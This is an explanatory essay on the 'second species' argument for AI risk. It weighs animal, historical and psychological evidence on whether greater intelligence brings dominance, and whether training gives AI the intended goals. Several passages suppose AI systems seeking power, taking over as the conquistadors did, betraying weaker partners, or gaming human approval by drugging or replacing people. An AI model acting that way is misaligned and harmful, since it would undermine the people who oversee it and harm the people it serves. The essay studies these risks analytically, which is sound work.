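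Large brains also have disadvantages. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found in 2016 that mammals with larger brains were at greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) uses this result to argue that a trait can help individuals survive while endangering their species. Dembitzer and colleagues considered the same disadvantage but found that larger-brained species had survived better. Both findings could be right, because a large brain might help a species cope with new dangers but also make it slower to replace its losses. The overall effect would then depend on the danger.

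None of these studies measured intelligence, and brain size is a poor substitute for it. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's, which is why researchers adjust for body size. The adjusted measure is still poor because brains do much more than solve problems. Amiel and colleagues point out that amphibians and reptiles have no direct equivalent of the forebrain that mammals and birds use for flexible thinking. A larger brain may help a toad mainly by giving it better senses or better control of its movements. Schwob and colleagues warn that brain measurements may be only a rough guide to particular mental skills.

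Surviving and spreading are also different from controlling other animals. A gecko that establishes itself on a new island has shown that it can cope there, but it may not have displaced any other animals.

### Survival over millions of years

Klotz argues that nobody has shown that general intelligence helps a species survive in the long run. Horseshoe crabs have been around for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion. Neither has anything like general intelligence. The asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out about 76% of species. The survivors tended to be small and eat a varied diet, and many lived in burrows or water. Intelligence is not among the factors that researchers have found helped species survive.

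Humans have existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy themselves. They went from farming to nuclear weapons in only about 10,000 years. Klotz thinks general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that creates threats to the species that uses it.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair to humans because it sets a group of related species against a single one. Primates or mammals would be a better match, and both have lasted far longer than 300,000 years. The mass extinctions are also a weak test, because no animal alive at the time was intelligent enough to foresee or deflect an asteroid. Klotz accepts that this objection is fair but replies that no such disaster has ever tested the level of intelligence it relies on. That reply seems right, and it leaves the question open.

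Even if Klotz is right, the second species argument still holds, because a species can wipe out many others without lasting long itself. In the same paper, Klotz argues that even a well-aligned artificial general intelligence could be dangerous, because its power to change the world might exceed its ability to foresee the consequences.

### What humans did to other species

Humans are the obvious example of an intelligent species controlling the fate of others, and the loss of the large Ice Age mammals may be an early sign of this. The extinctions were worst in the Americas and Oceania, where people were newcomers and the animals had never learned to fear them. But the climate was also changing fast, especially between about 25,000 and 12,000 years ago. Among the studies that Dembitzer and colleagues cite, Sandom and colleagues (2014) linked the extinctions worldwide to humans rather than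 climate, while Stewart and colleagues (2021) found that declines in North America matched changes in climate rather than human population growth. Other researchers blame a combination of the two. The geographical pattern suggests that humans played a large part in the extinctions, though Australia and South America may also have had harsher climate changes.

Hunters could have driven large mammals to extinction without killing many at a time, because large mammals breed slowly. Suppose a population of 100,000 would grow by 4% a year without hunting, and hunters kill 5% a year. The population then shrinks by 1% a year and is gone after about 1,150 years. Over one hunter's 20-year career, it shrinks by less than a fifth. The hunters could therefore wipe out the species without intending to, or even noticing the decline.

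If humans did cause many of these extinctions, they became dangerous to other species long before they had cities or writing, and they caused them without malice, much as an indifferent AI might. Much also depended on the species being hunted, since one that bred quickly could have withstood the same hunting.

Neanderthals are a closer parallel to what people might face with AI, because they were nearly our equals. Bostrom asked in 2015 why neither they nor the chimpanzees had "flicked the off switch to humanity". He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary, able to anticipate threats and plan around them.

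The evidence doesn't establish that Neanderthals died out because modern humans were more intelligent. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, and they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Researchers disagree about how much competition with modern humans, climate swings, and the Neanderthals' small, inbred populations each contributed. Modern humans also absorbed some Neanderthals by interbreeding with them, and most people outside Africa today have roughly 1% to 2% Neanderthal DNA. If competition was decisive, larger groups or wider trading networks might have mattered more than greater intelligence. That wouldn't be very comforting, because it would mean that one kind of human could replace another without being much more intelligent.

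### Culture or individual intelligence

Another objection to step one is that humans owe their power to culture, meaning the knowledge that people pass on to each other and store in tools and writing. Readers of the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* discuss this objection, and one summarises *The Secret of Our Success* by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Chimpanzees beat people on some tests of working memory. European explorers died in places where the local people knew how to live. Some small, isolated societies forgot how to make complex things such as boats, and someone with a physics degree would probably not know how to make bronze.

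Another reader quotes the writer David Chapman, who says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, until technologies began to accumulate a few thousand years ago. If Ice Age hunters helped wipe out the mammoths, Chapman's date is much too late. But those hunters had culture too, including spears, fire and knowledge of how their prey behaved.

Culture explains why people today are so much more powerful than people 50,000 years ago, who had much the same brains, but not why humans built up a culture and chimpanzees didn't. A chimpanzee raised in a human home never learns to read or hold a conversation. Something about the individual human brain lets people absorb what others know, whether a gift for language, imitation or general reasoning. So individual intelligence of some kind was probably necessary, but it gave people little control over the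 world until they had accumulated enough knowledge.

If individual intelligence explains human control over other animals, a machine much more intelligent than any person would have the same kind of advantage over people that people have over gorillas.

If culture explains human dominance, being cleverer than any one person might not be enough for an AI to become dominant, as Grace argues. But AI is well placed to benefit from culture. Language models have already learned from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that it takes 20 to 30 years to train a human expert, while an AI could copy itself in seconds or minutes. The copy would start with everything the original knew. On this view, the main danger would come from large numbers of AI systems that learn from each other, even if none of them was a genius.

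According to the post, this probably would not put humans in the chimpanzees' position. Humans build up knowledge over generations and chimpanzees barely do, whereas AI would only do better what humans already do. People can also learn from a more capable party, which gorillas never could. If an AI discovers a new drug or a new way to secure computers, people can use it too, provided the AI shares it and they can understand it.

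That might not be enough if AI were much faster. Another commenter imagines waking up for one day a month while everyone else carries on as normal, and expects to be completely overwhelmed after a few of those days. A person in that position would understand language, science and technology as well as anyone, but would have little influence over events.

### One dominant species

Clever animals other than humans don't seem to control the species around them. AI Impacts gives the example of elephants, which are much more intelligent than moths but haven't clearly dominated them in any sense. This example is weaker than it looks, because elephants and moths rarely want the same thing. When an elephant does destroy a moth's home by pulling down a tree, it can do so because of its size rather than its intelligence.

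Chimpanzees and leopards are a better test, since leopards eat chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter, but they haven't driven leopards out of the forest. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that leopards and lions quite often kill chimpanzees, and that there doesn't seem to be a general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls it.

Competing animals also often hold back from all-out fights. In the same Facebook debate, Zador said that killing other creatures is not a particularly common solution in the natural world. John Maynard Smith and George Price offered an explanation in 1973 with a model now known as the Hawk–Dove game. Two animals want something worth *V*. A "hawk" always fights for it, and a "dove" gives way to a hawk but shares with another dove. If two hawks meet, one wins *V* and the other suffers an injury that costs *C*. When *C* is greater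 than *V*, hawks and doves do equally well once the proportion of hawks is

*p* = *V*/*C*.

In the hawk-dove model, the share of hawks in a population depends on how much an animal can gain by fighting compared with how much an injury would harm it. Intelligence isn't a variable. If the prize adds 2 units of fitness and an injury subtracts 10, only a fifth of the population will be hawks.

The model is about evenly matched animals of one species, so it applies only loosely to humans and gorillas. But it suggests why humans show gorillas so little of the restraint that gorillas show each other. A person with a gun or a bulldozer faces almost no risk from a gorilla. An AI that could defeat people at almost no risk to itself would have equally little reason to hold back, unless it cared about them. Intelligence would matter here because it can make conflict less dangerous for the animal or AI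 that has it, though a chimpanzee's intelligence doesn't make it safe to fight a leopard.

Humans are therefore the only good example of what the second species argument describes, and a single example is hard to learn from. People also chose this example because humans dominate, which makes it weak evidence that intelligence leads to dominance. And humans differ from other apes in many ways. They have language, skilled hands and an ability to cooperate with strangers in huge numbers, and they can eat almost anything once they have cooked it. Any of these might have been essential, and nobody can test whether a species with human intelligence but without skilled hands would have become dominant.

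AI also has a different mixture of strengths. AI Impacts points out that the term "cognitive abilities" is very broad. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any human, but it has no power over anyone. An AI might be far better than people at mathematics and still lack some ability that human control depends on, though it might make up for this, for instance by paying people to do physical work for it.

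Humans gained control over the fate of nearly every other large animal, almost certainly in part because of their mental abilities. This single example shows that such dominance is possible, which is enough to take the gorilla problem seriously. It doesn't tell us how likely AI is to gain similar control.

The animal evidence is consistent with two accounts of how power depends on intelligence. The first is that there was a single threshold, such as language or cumulative culture, which humans have already crossed. A more intelligent machine would then have an advantage over humans, but not an overwhelming one. The second is that power keeps growing with intelligence, and humans are only the first species intelligent enough for the effect to be noticeable. We would need to observe a species well above the human level to tell which account is right, and no such species has ever existed.

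## Intelligence, conquest and the pursuit of power among people

Differences in intelligence among people offer another test of whether the more intelligent party ends up in charge. Hinton thinks it nearly always does. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead* (2023), he asked his interviewer for cases where a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. The interviewer couldn't think of any, and Hinton said the only one he knew was a baby controlling its mother. He ruled out Covid because the virus causes trouble but doesn't decide what should happen, so it is "not in charge".

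### The mother and the baby

Hinton didn't find the example reassuring. A mother is "wired so that she can't stand the baby crying", he said, and she cares about its welfare. He also expected the gap in intelligence between AI and people to be larger than the gap between a mother and her baby.

Hinton has since turned the example into a proposal. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports a conference speech in which Hinton urged developers to give AI "maternal instincts". He argued that most superintelligent AIs with these instincts would keep them because they wouldn't want people to die. Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, reports that Hinton no longer expects people to keep control by outthinking AI. He wants people to make AI care more about humans than about itself, while they still can.

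But a baby doesn't control its mother the way an employer controls an employee. It can get her out of bed at three in the morning, but it can't refuse a vaccination or decide where the family lives. The mother is in charge and uses her power largely for the baby's benefit. Hinton seems to accept this. TechCentral.ie quotes him as wanting "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because you can fire an assistant but not your mother.

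TechCentral.ie objects that the mother metaphor is sexist because it assumes that care is feminine. But the same argument can be made with other carers. Someone looking after a father with dementia is also more capable than he is, yet spends the day meeting his needs. In both cases the weaker person's safety depends mainly on what the stronger person wants, and some carers are neglectful.

### Slavery and infant kings

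*‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot* (Withers and Burt, 2025), a pair of letters to the Guardian, offers counterexamples. Rachel Withers argued that mindless things, such as coronaviruses, constantly regulate what people do. This is true, but she uses "control" more loosely than Hinton does. George Burt cited slavery and political oppression, which succeed whether or not the oppressors are more intelligent than the people they oppress.

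Burt's examples refute the claim that a mother and baby are the only case of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. The philosopher Epictetus was a slave in Rome, and Frederick Douglass, one of the great American writers of his century, spent his first twenty years in slavery. Both were surely cleverer than most slaveholders. Slaveholders kept control through violence, with the law and armed neighbours on their side. Many American states also made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, which suggests that slaveholders feared what the people they enslaved might do with more knowledge.

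The gap in intelligence in these cases was small. A slaveholder could understand an escape plan if he discovered it, and could guess where someone might run. Even so, control sometimes failed, as in 1791, when enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue began the revolt that created Haiti. Burt's examples don't answer a later version of Hinton's question, quoted by LBC, which asks about control by "much less intelligent things".

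Child kings are a closer comparison, because the adults around them were far more capable. Henry VI became king of England in 1422 at nine months old. Rival lords governed for him and kept one another in check, and he took over when he was old enough. Edward V became king in 1483 at the age of 12, and within three months the uncle who was supposed to protect him had taken the throne. Henry was also deposed, but as an adult. The gap in ability was wider for Henry, so it can't explain why only Edward lost his crown as a child. Whether anyone powerful was able and willing to stop the regent seems to have mattered more. However, Henry's protectors were other adults, so his case doesn't show that a baby can restrain an adult.

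### Advisers who are cleverer than their leaders

LeCun's counterexample, as quoted by Harrison Dupré, is that political, business and military leaders often have staff and advisers who are smarter than they are. "Why would people feel threatened leading machines that are smarter than them?" he asked. Shibu reports that LeCun expects people to be the boss of superintelligent AI in the same way.

He is right about advisers, but a president who doubts one economist can ask another, and can usually follow the explanation. The adviser also needs a salary and can go to prison for fraud. These checks work less well as the gap in intelligence widens. A seven-year-old who inherited a company might have the legal right to overrule its finance director, but wouldn't know when to use it. The child could ask a second accountant, but would have to take that accountant's word too.

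A leader can stay in charge in name while an adviser makes the decisions. That may be fine if the adviser is loyal, and LeCun thinks AI will be loyal because people will set its goals. He and Hinton disagree about how hard it is to set those goals, but both are relying on the machine's goals to keep people safe. Neither expects people to outwit a superintelligence, although LeCun does expect good AI systems to stop bad ones.

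### What clever people want

LeCun also argues that intelligence doesn't make people want power. Belshaw's *AI, domination, and moral character* quotes LeCun's remark that if the smartest people wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful. This doesn't follow, since Einstein could have wanted power and failed to get it. Better evidence is that he turned down the presidency of Israel in 1952, although the post was largely ceremonial.

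Psychologists use the term "dark triad" for three traits that involve exploiting other people. Machiavellians manipulate others and have few firm morals, narcissists feel superior, and psychopaths lack empathy and remorse. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples with 10,313 participants to test two opposite hypotheses. The "evil genius" hypothesis predicts that more intelligent people score higher on these traits, perhaps because they can get away with more, while the "compensatory" hypothesis predicts that less intelligent people do, because they can't succeed by other means.

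The results supported neither idea. The average correlations were between −0.05 and 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. More intelligent students were slightly more Machiavellian (0.079), but in samples of other adults the relationship was slightly negative (−0.043).

*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* drew on 143 studies and included offenders, whom O'Boyle and colleagues had left out. Intelligence correlated at 0.024 with Machiavellianism, 0.025 with narcissism and −0.075 with psychopathy. Only the last correlation was clearly different from zero. If intelligence and psychopathy both follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.075 means that the more intelligent of two random people will be the more psychopathic about 48% of the time, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated. This small effect came from the impulsive and criminal side of psychopathy. Superficial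 charm and manipulation had no link with intelligence.

The paper's analysis of pooled raw data from seven of the studies found a much stronger negative correlation of −0.32. That analysis covered only 966 people, many with high psychopathy scores, so the paper treats the larger analysis as more reliable.

Clever people might be better at hiding these traits, which would make the true correlations higher than the measured ones. O'Boyle and colleagues warn that people may not answer questionnaires about them honestly. This matters less for psychopathy in the second analysis, because in most of those studies trained assessors filled in a checklist.

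The dark triad is also only a rough guide to the desire for power, because its tests don't measure ordinary ambition. Many people want to run something without wanting to exploit anyone. The studies do show that cleverer people are not noticeably more callous or manipulative, which is strong evidence against the idea that intelligence by itself makes people predatory.

### Who gets power

LeCun says that the desire to dominate "is not correlated with intelligence at all" (Perrigo, in *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*). The interviewer replies, "But it is correlated with domination." Both can be right. If power goes to the people who want it most, the cleverest people may have little of it even if they were capable of winning it.

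Intelligence helps people become leaders, though not much. *Intelligence and leadership* (2004), a meta-analysis of 151 samples by Judge, Colbert and Ilies, puts the correlation at 0.21. It rises to 0.27 after a correction for the narrow range of ability in many studies. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would be the stronger leader 57% to 59% of the time.

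With a correlation this weak, the most powerful people will rarely be the most intelligent. Someone whose leadership is one in a million is about 4.75 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.27, we should expect their intelligence to be about 1.3 standard deviations above average (0.27 × 4.75), an IQ of around 119. Roughly one person in ten is more intelligent than that. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that "physicists are not running the world". We would expect this even if intelligence always helped people gain power, as long as other things helped more.

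The post mainly argues that companies are making AI better at specific tasks such as coding, and that these skills bring little power. This is a fair point about systems that excel only at technical work. But a superintelligence, by the usual definition, would also be better than people at persuasion and political strategy, and the post accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills.

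Too much intelligence may even handicap a leader. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) studied 379 middle managers, mostly in Europe, whose leadership was rated by the people around them. Ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell, although the main analysis could use only 171 of the managers. Simonton had predicted that ratings would peak for leaders about 1.2 standard deviations above the average intelligence of the group they lead. He argued that people struggle to follow the ideas and language of someone much cleverer than they are, and may find that person aloof.

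This may not mean that a superintelligence would be a poor politician. Simonton's theory assumes that clever leaders don't simplify what they say, but a language model can already explain the same idea to a physicist or a ten-year-old. The ratings also measure how leaders come across, which may differ from what they achieve. Antonakis and colleagues point out that the most intelligent American presidents won office by the narrowest margins, yet estimates of presidents' intelligence correlate at 0.55 with historians' ratings of their performance. Intelligence seems to have helped presidents more in office than in getting elected.

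### Cooperation in a repeated game

Clever people might also be better at seeing when cooperation benefits them. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2015), in *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave volunteers a reasoning test of 30 visual puzzles. Two days later they put those who had scored above the median in one session and the rest in another. In the main experiment, they didn't tell the volunteers why they were grouped this way. The volunteers then played a prisoner's dilemma for money, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better in a single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. After each round, there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again. When a game ended, everyone got a new partner.

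The two groups cooperated about equally often at first. Cooperation then rose in the high-scoring sessions until almost everyone cooperated, while it declined in the low-scoring ones. By the end, players in the low-scoring sessions followed an always-defect strategy more than half the time, while hardly anyone in the high-scoring sessions did. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50%, the difference between the groups disappeared.

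Some arithmetic shows why future rounds matter. Suppose you and a partner each get 48 points a round if you both cooperate and 25 if you both defect. If only one of you defects, the defector gets 50 and the other gets 12. Your partner cooperates until you defect, then defects for the rest of the game.

| Chance of another round | Average number of rounds | Total if you cooperate | Total if you defect from the start |
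|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4 | 192 | 125 |
| 50% | 2 | 96 | 75 |

Cooperation can earn you more in both cases, but it is a gamble because your partner may always defect. If so, cooperating in the first round loses you 13 points (25 − 12). With a 75% chance of another round, the possible gain is 67 points, so the gamble is worthwhile if at least 16% of partners will return your cooperation. With a 50% chance, the possible gain is only 21 points, so at least 38% of partners must return it. The high scorers seem to have responded to incentives like these. Proto and colleagues describe the high scorers' cooperation as "payoff sensitive" and not automatic.

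This is good news about intelligence only while the other side can make betrayal expensive. Let *R* be what a player gets each round from mutual cooperation, *T* what it gets in the round when it betrays its partner, and *P* what it gets each round after that. If *δ* is the chance of another round, cooperation pays when

*R* > (1 − *δ*)*T* + *δP*.

With the numbers above, this holds whenever *δ* is more than 0.08. Suppose instead that one player is so strong that its partner can't punish it, and it can take 50 points every round. *P* is then 50 instead of 25, so the right-hand side is always 50, which is more than 48. The strong player does better by betraying its partner however long the game lasts, and a more intelligent player would notice this sooner.

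The players in Proto and colleagues' experiment all had the same options and faced partners of roughly their own ability, so it doesn't show how clever people treat those who are less clever or less powerful. Another experiment they describe, by Burks and colleagues (2009), suggests that the motive for cooperating isn't always calculation. In a trust game that players played only once, people with higher IQs sent more money to a stranger. They also returned more when a stranger had trusted them with a lot, even though they could have kept it without penalty, but returned less when a stranger had trusted them with little. People like this might treat a weaker party decently out of a sense of fairness, which a machine would have only if its training had produced it.

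### Mexico and Peru

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that the Spanish conquests in the Americas are precedents for an AI takeover, because they show that a group with a moderate advantage can defeat opponents who vastly outnumber it. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and by August 1521 he had taken Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro used a force of 168 men to capture Atahualpa, the ruler of the Inca Empire.

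Weapons explain part of this. The Spaniards had horses and steel swords and armour, while their opponents had no horses or steel and wore quilted cotton armour. When Pizarro's men ambushed Atahualpa in the town square of Cajamarca, they killed thousands of his mostly unarmed followers without losing a soldier. But the Spaniards sometimes lost despite their better weapons. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men in one night. Inca forces later trapped several Spanish columns in mountain gorges and destroyed them with boulders.

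Disease weakened the Aztec and Inca empires in ways that Spanish weapons could not. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan a few months after Cortés fled, and it killed much of the population, including the new emperor. In Peru, an epidemic may have killed Atahualpa's father, although historians disagree about this. The father's death led to a civil war between two of his sons, which Atahualpa had only just won when Pizarro arrived.

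Even so, the Spaniards could hardly have succeeded without local allies. At the final siege of Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of Indigenous soldiers, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Pizarro got help from supporters of Atahualpa's defeated brother and from peoples who resented Inca rule.

Organisation helped the Spaniards, who had decades of experience from conquering the Caribbean islands and kept receiving men and supplies by ship. The organisation of the Aztec and Inca empires also helped them, because each empire depended heavily on a single ruler whom the Spaniards could seize. Atahualpa, the Inca emperor, went on giving orders from captivity, and his generals largely obeyed. Seizing the ruler worked less well in Mexico, where the Aztecs eventually stopped obeying their captive emperor and chose another.

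How much each of these contributed is hard to judge, but a failed expedition provides some evidence. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida. They had much the same weapons as Cortés, but no powerful allies and no empire to take over. Eight years later, four of them reached Mexico. People remember Cortés and Pizarro because they won, so their stories make conquest by a small group look easier than it was.

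None of this shows that the more intelligent side won. There is no good reason to think that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs or Incas, who ran large empires and built cities that amazed the invaders. The Spaniards had inherited steel and horses from earlier generations, and their resistance to smallpox came from growing up where it was common. The Tlaxcalans weren't fools either. They used Cortés to destroy their enemy, but they didn't know what Spain would do next.

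The conquests are therefore evidence about what happens when one side has an advantage. They are relevant to AI if greater intelligence would give a machine comparable advantages, such as better weapons or a better understanding of its opponents' politics. That seems plausible, but it needs a separate argument. The conquests do weaken the objection that AI systems would have to be stronger than all of humanity combined to prevail. Cortés never faced a united Mexico, and an AI might likewise find people willing to help it against their rivals. But people are building AI themselves and can study it as they go, whereas the Aztecs had no warning.

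The conquests also do not show what a more capable party will want. Cortés and Pizarro set out to get gold and land, and would have wanted both even if they had been less capable.

### From narrow gaps to wide ones

About 95% of people have IQs between 70 and 130. Any two people in that range can generally talk, trade and guess each other's plans. The evidence about advisers and managers comes from within this range, so we can't use it to infer how power works across a much wider gap in intelligence. Similarly, a few centimetres of height make little difference in a fight between two adults, even though an adult will nearly always beat a toddler.

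We can't assume the trend continues at higher levels of intelligence either. Among the middle managers, extra intelligence went from helping to hurting at an IQ of about 120, and someone who tested only managers below that level would have missed the change. A superintelligence might gain far more from its intelligence than any person does, or it might run into limits that nobody has encountered.

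The evidence about motives is limited in a different way, because nearly everyone in the dark triad studies, whatever their IQ, had the same basic evolved drives, including attachment to other people and a concern for status. The near-zero correlations show that, within the human range, greater intelligence leaves these drives much as they were. Even with more participants, such studies couldn't show how a mind that started with different drives would behave.

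People also share weaknesses that limit what even the most ruthless can do. A tyrant has to sleep, grows old and needs soldiers who will obey. An AI that could copy itself and do without human helpers would be free of these limits, so whether it shared human motives would matter much more.

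## What evolution and human history imply about AI goals

Human motives have causes, and we have reason to expect a machine to share a motive only if something in the machine's history would also cause it. Dolphins and tuna are only distantly related, but both are streamlined because that reduces drag in water. Submarines are streamlined for the same reason. Tuna also lay eggs, but moving through water doesn't require that, so we have no reason to expect it of submarines.

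An effect can occur without its usual cause, because something else may produce it. Nuclear submarines have no gills, but they get oxygen from seawater by running an electric current through it, because their crews need to breathe. So if animals have some tendency because of natural selection, and natural selection never acted on AI, then the fact that animals have it gives us no reason either to expect it in AI or to rule it out.

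### Machines that never evolved

In Scientific American, LeCun and Zador argue that animals have a survival instinct because intelligence evolved to help them survive and reproduce. AI did not go through natural selection, they say, so its intelligence is "decoupled" from survival and can serve whatever goals people set. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2018) says that human reasoning "comes bundled" with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is competitive. He points out that jets fly better than eagles, but nobody worries that they will swoop down and seize our cattle. He says an AI that people designed could be more like the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans to eat. His *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*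 attributes despots to natural selection acting on "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate".

The argument that AI has no inborn drive to survive holds up. Animals that fought for their lives left more descendants than animals that didn't, and nothing similar happened to computer chips. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* notes that cattle still kick and bleat in distress after thousands of years of domestication. Their breeders had to work against an existing instinct, whereas a new neural network starts as random numbers.

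But AI could still seek power as a means to some other goal, or training could teach it to. Suppose natural selection, usefulness and training would each make an AI seek power with probabilities *e*, *u* and *t*, independently of one another. The probability that at least one of them does is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *u*)(1 − *t*).

If all three are 20%, *P* is about 49%. LeCun and Zador give a good reason to set *e* to zero, which lowers *P* to 36%. These numbers are made up, but they show why removing one cause may leave much of the risk in place.

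Pinker's contrast between designed and evolved minds also leaves out training. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that engineers "failed at crafting AI, but eventually succeeded in growing it". Whether AI will serve "whatever goals we set for it" therefore depends on how well developers can set goals by training. Yudkowsky and Soares think evolution gives reason to be pessimistic about that.

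### Contraception and gradient descent

Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this that training an AI to behave well won't give it the goals its developers intended. In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online material for their book, they add that people compete much harder for places at Ivy League universities than to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors. Most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. An AI trained to be friendly might likewise pursue something that only resembles friendliness, in forms no human would want.

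Many people want children. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a thought experiment about a treatment that replaces all of a person's DNA with other molecular machinery and makes them immune to disease. They expect most parents would eventually be delighted for their children to have it, which would show that parents care about their children rather than their genes. They may well be right, but no such treatment exists. The world's population has more than doubled since the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, although birth rates have fallen in every region.

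How much this tells us about AI depends on how similar evolution is to training. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training measures the error in the model's predictions and works out how the error would change if each parameter were slightly different. It then adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new *θ* = *θ* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*θ*,

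where *θ* is a parameter, *L* is the error and *η* sets the size of the step. This method is called gradient descent. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, points out that under some assumptions evolution behaves the same way in the limit. If taller animals have more offspring, for example, average height is expected to rise, and to rise faster the bigger the advantage.

The two processes share the feature that matters most here. Both act on behaviour, and affect motives only through the behaviour they produce. For most of human history, a desire for sex and a desire for descendants led to much the same behaviour, so natural selection had little reason to favour the second. Let *d* be the fraction of situations in which two motives lead to different behaviour. The probability that *n* situations include none of these is

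(1 − *d*)ⁿ.

If *d* is zero, no amount of training will favour the intended motive over the other. If *d* is one in a thousand, 10,000 training situations will include about ten that separate the motives, and the chance that they include none is about 1 in 22,000.

The evolutionary argument therefore supports the claim that training can reward the right behaviour and still produce the wrong goal, as happened with the labyrinth robot. It gives much weaker support to the claim that this will usually happen, because evolution and training differ in several ways.

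One difference between evolution and AI training is that a large model can store far more information than a genome. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares put the human genome at about 750 megabytes. The 405 billion parameters of the language model Llama 3.1 405B take up about a thousand times as much space at two bytes each. They think real friendship evolved partly because a small genome couldn't hold a complete guide to faking it, while a model trained by gradient descent has room for huge numbers of rules about when honesty is useful. Even with the genome's limits, most species didn't evolve anything like human friendship, and lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs.

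The extra room could also help a model learn what people want in more detail. The more gradient descent differs from natural selection, the weaker contraception is as evidence about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves warn against loose biological analogies.

Evolution and AI training also differ in what the learner understands. In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't make them want it directly. Language models encounter human values throughout their training. This removes one obstacle to giving them the right goals, although a system can understand a value without adopting it.

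Pope also thinks learning within a lifetime is a better comparison. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he objects to using the growth of human abilities as a model for AI training, because genes set up a brain that then learns from experience, whereas gradient descent adjusts the network that does the thinking. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* adds that evolution kept changing its criteria for which traits to favour, while developers can keep theirs the same. This advantage is only partial, since developers often train a model in several stages with different criteria.

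The biggest difference between evolution and AI training is that developers can test a model in unusual situations, examine its inner workings and retrain it if they don't like what they find. Nobody checked whether early humans wanted descendants or just sex. For this reason, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* compares training to a breeder choosing animals. Breeders have made most dogs friendly. But Darwin, whom Human Progress quotes, noted that a breeder can act only on "external and visible characters", and developers also still rely mainly on visible behaviour.

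Developers can raise the formula's *d* by creating situations in which good and bad motives would lead to different behaviour. They can't safely do this for the situation that matters most, a real chance to take control of the world. A fake chance would have to fool a system clever enough to succeed given a real one.

### Bear fat and ice cream

Human tastes are a milder case of the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who know that humans evolved to crave fat, sugar and salt. The aliens might predict that our favourite treat would be bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but supermarkets sell ice cream.

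The blog post *And it was surprisingly good* describes a gathering of bloggers where someone served bear fat this way. The six people who filled in a survey gave it an average of 8.5 out of 10, the same as they gave ice cream. They were volunteers comparing a novelty with their memory of ice cream, so this isn't good evidence about which tastes better. But it suggests the aliens would have been right about the kind of food people like.

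Yudkowsky replied that a snack this delicious ought to be a commercial success. Other readers pointed out that bears are very hard to farm, and that aliens who thought about farming might have predicted cream and plant sugar. Knowing where a taste came from seems to narrow down what people will want, and knowing more about how they live seems to narrow it further.

But a rough prediction may not be enough for AI. Someone might correctly predict that a system trained on human approval would want something like approval, without knowing whether it would earn people's approval by helping them, drug them until they approved of everything, or replace them with machines that praised it.

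The book's example of sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories, is less convincing. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* notes that too much sugar harms health and fertility, so replacing it with sucralose may help people survive and reproduce. An analogy that can support either side is poor evidence. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that AI researchers no longer need one because they can observe how trained models behave in unfamiliar situations, and that even poor evidence of this kind is better than an analogy with evolution.

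### What models inherit from human writing

Even if AI never evolved, it might acquire evolved motives from human writing. Language models learn to predict text by people who were ambitious, frightened, loyal or ashamed. The models lack the genes and hormones behind those motives, but imitation could produce similar behaviour without them.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that learning to predict human text would make a language model care about what humans care about, because you don't have to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say. They compare the model to a person shut in a box with trillions of examples of conversation between aliens. That person could get very good at predicting the aliens without coming to care about what they care about.

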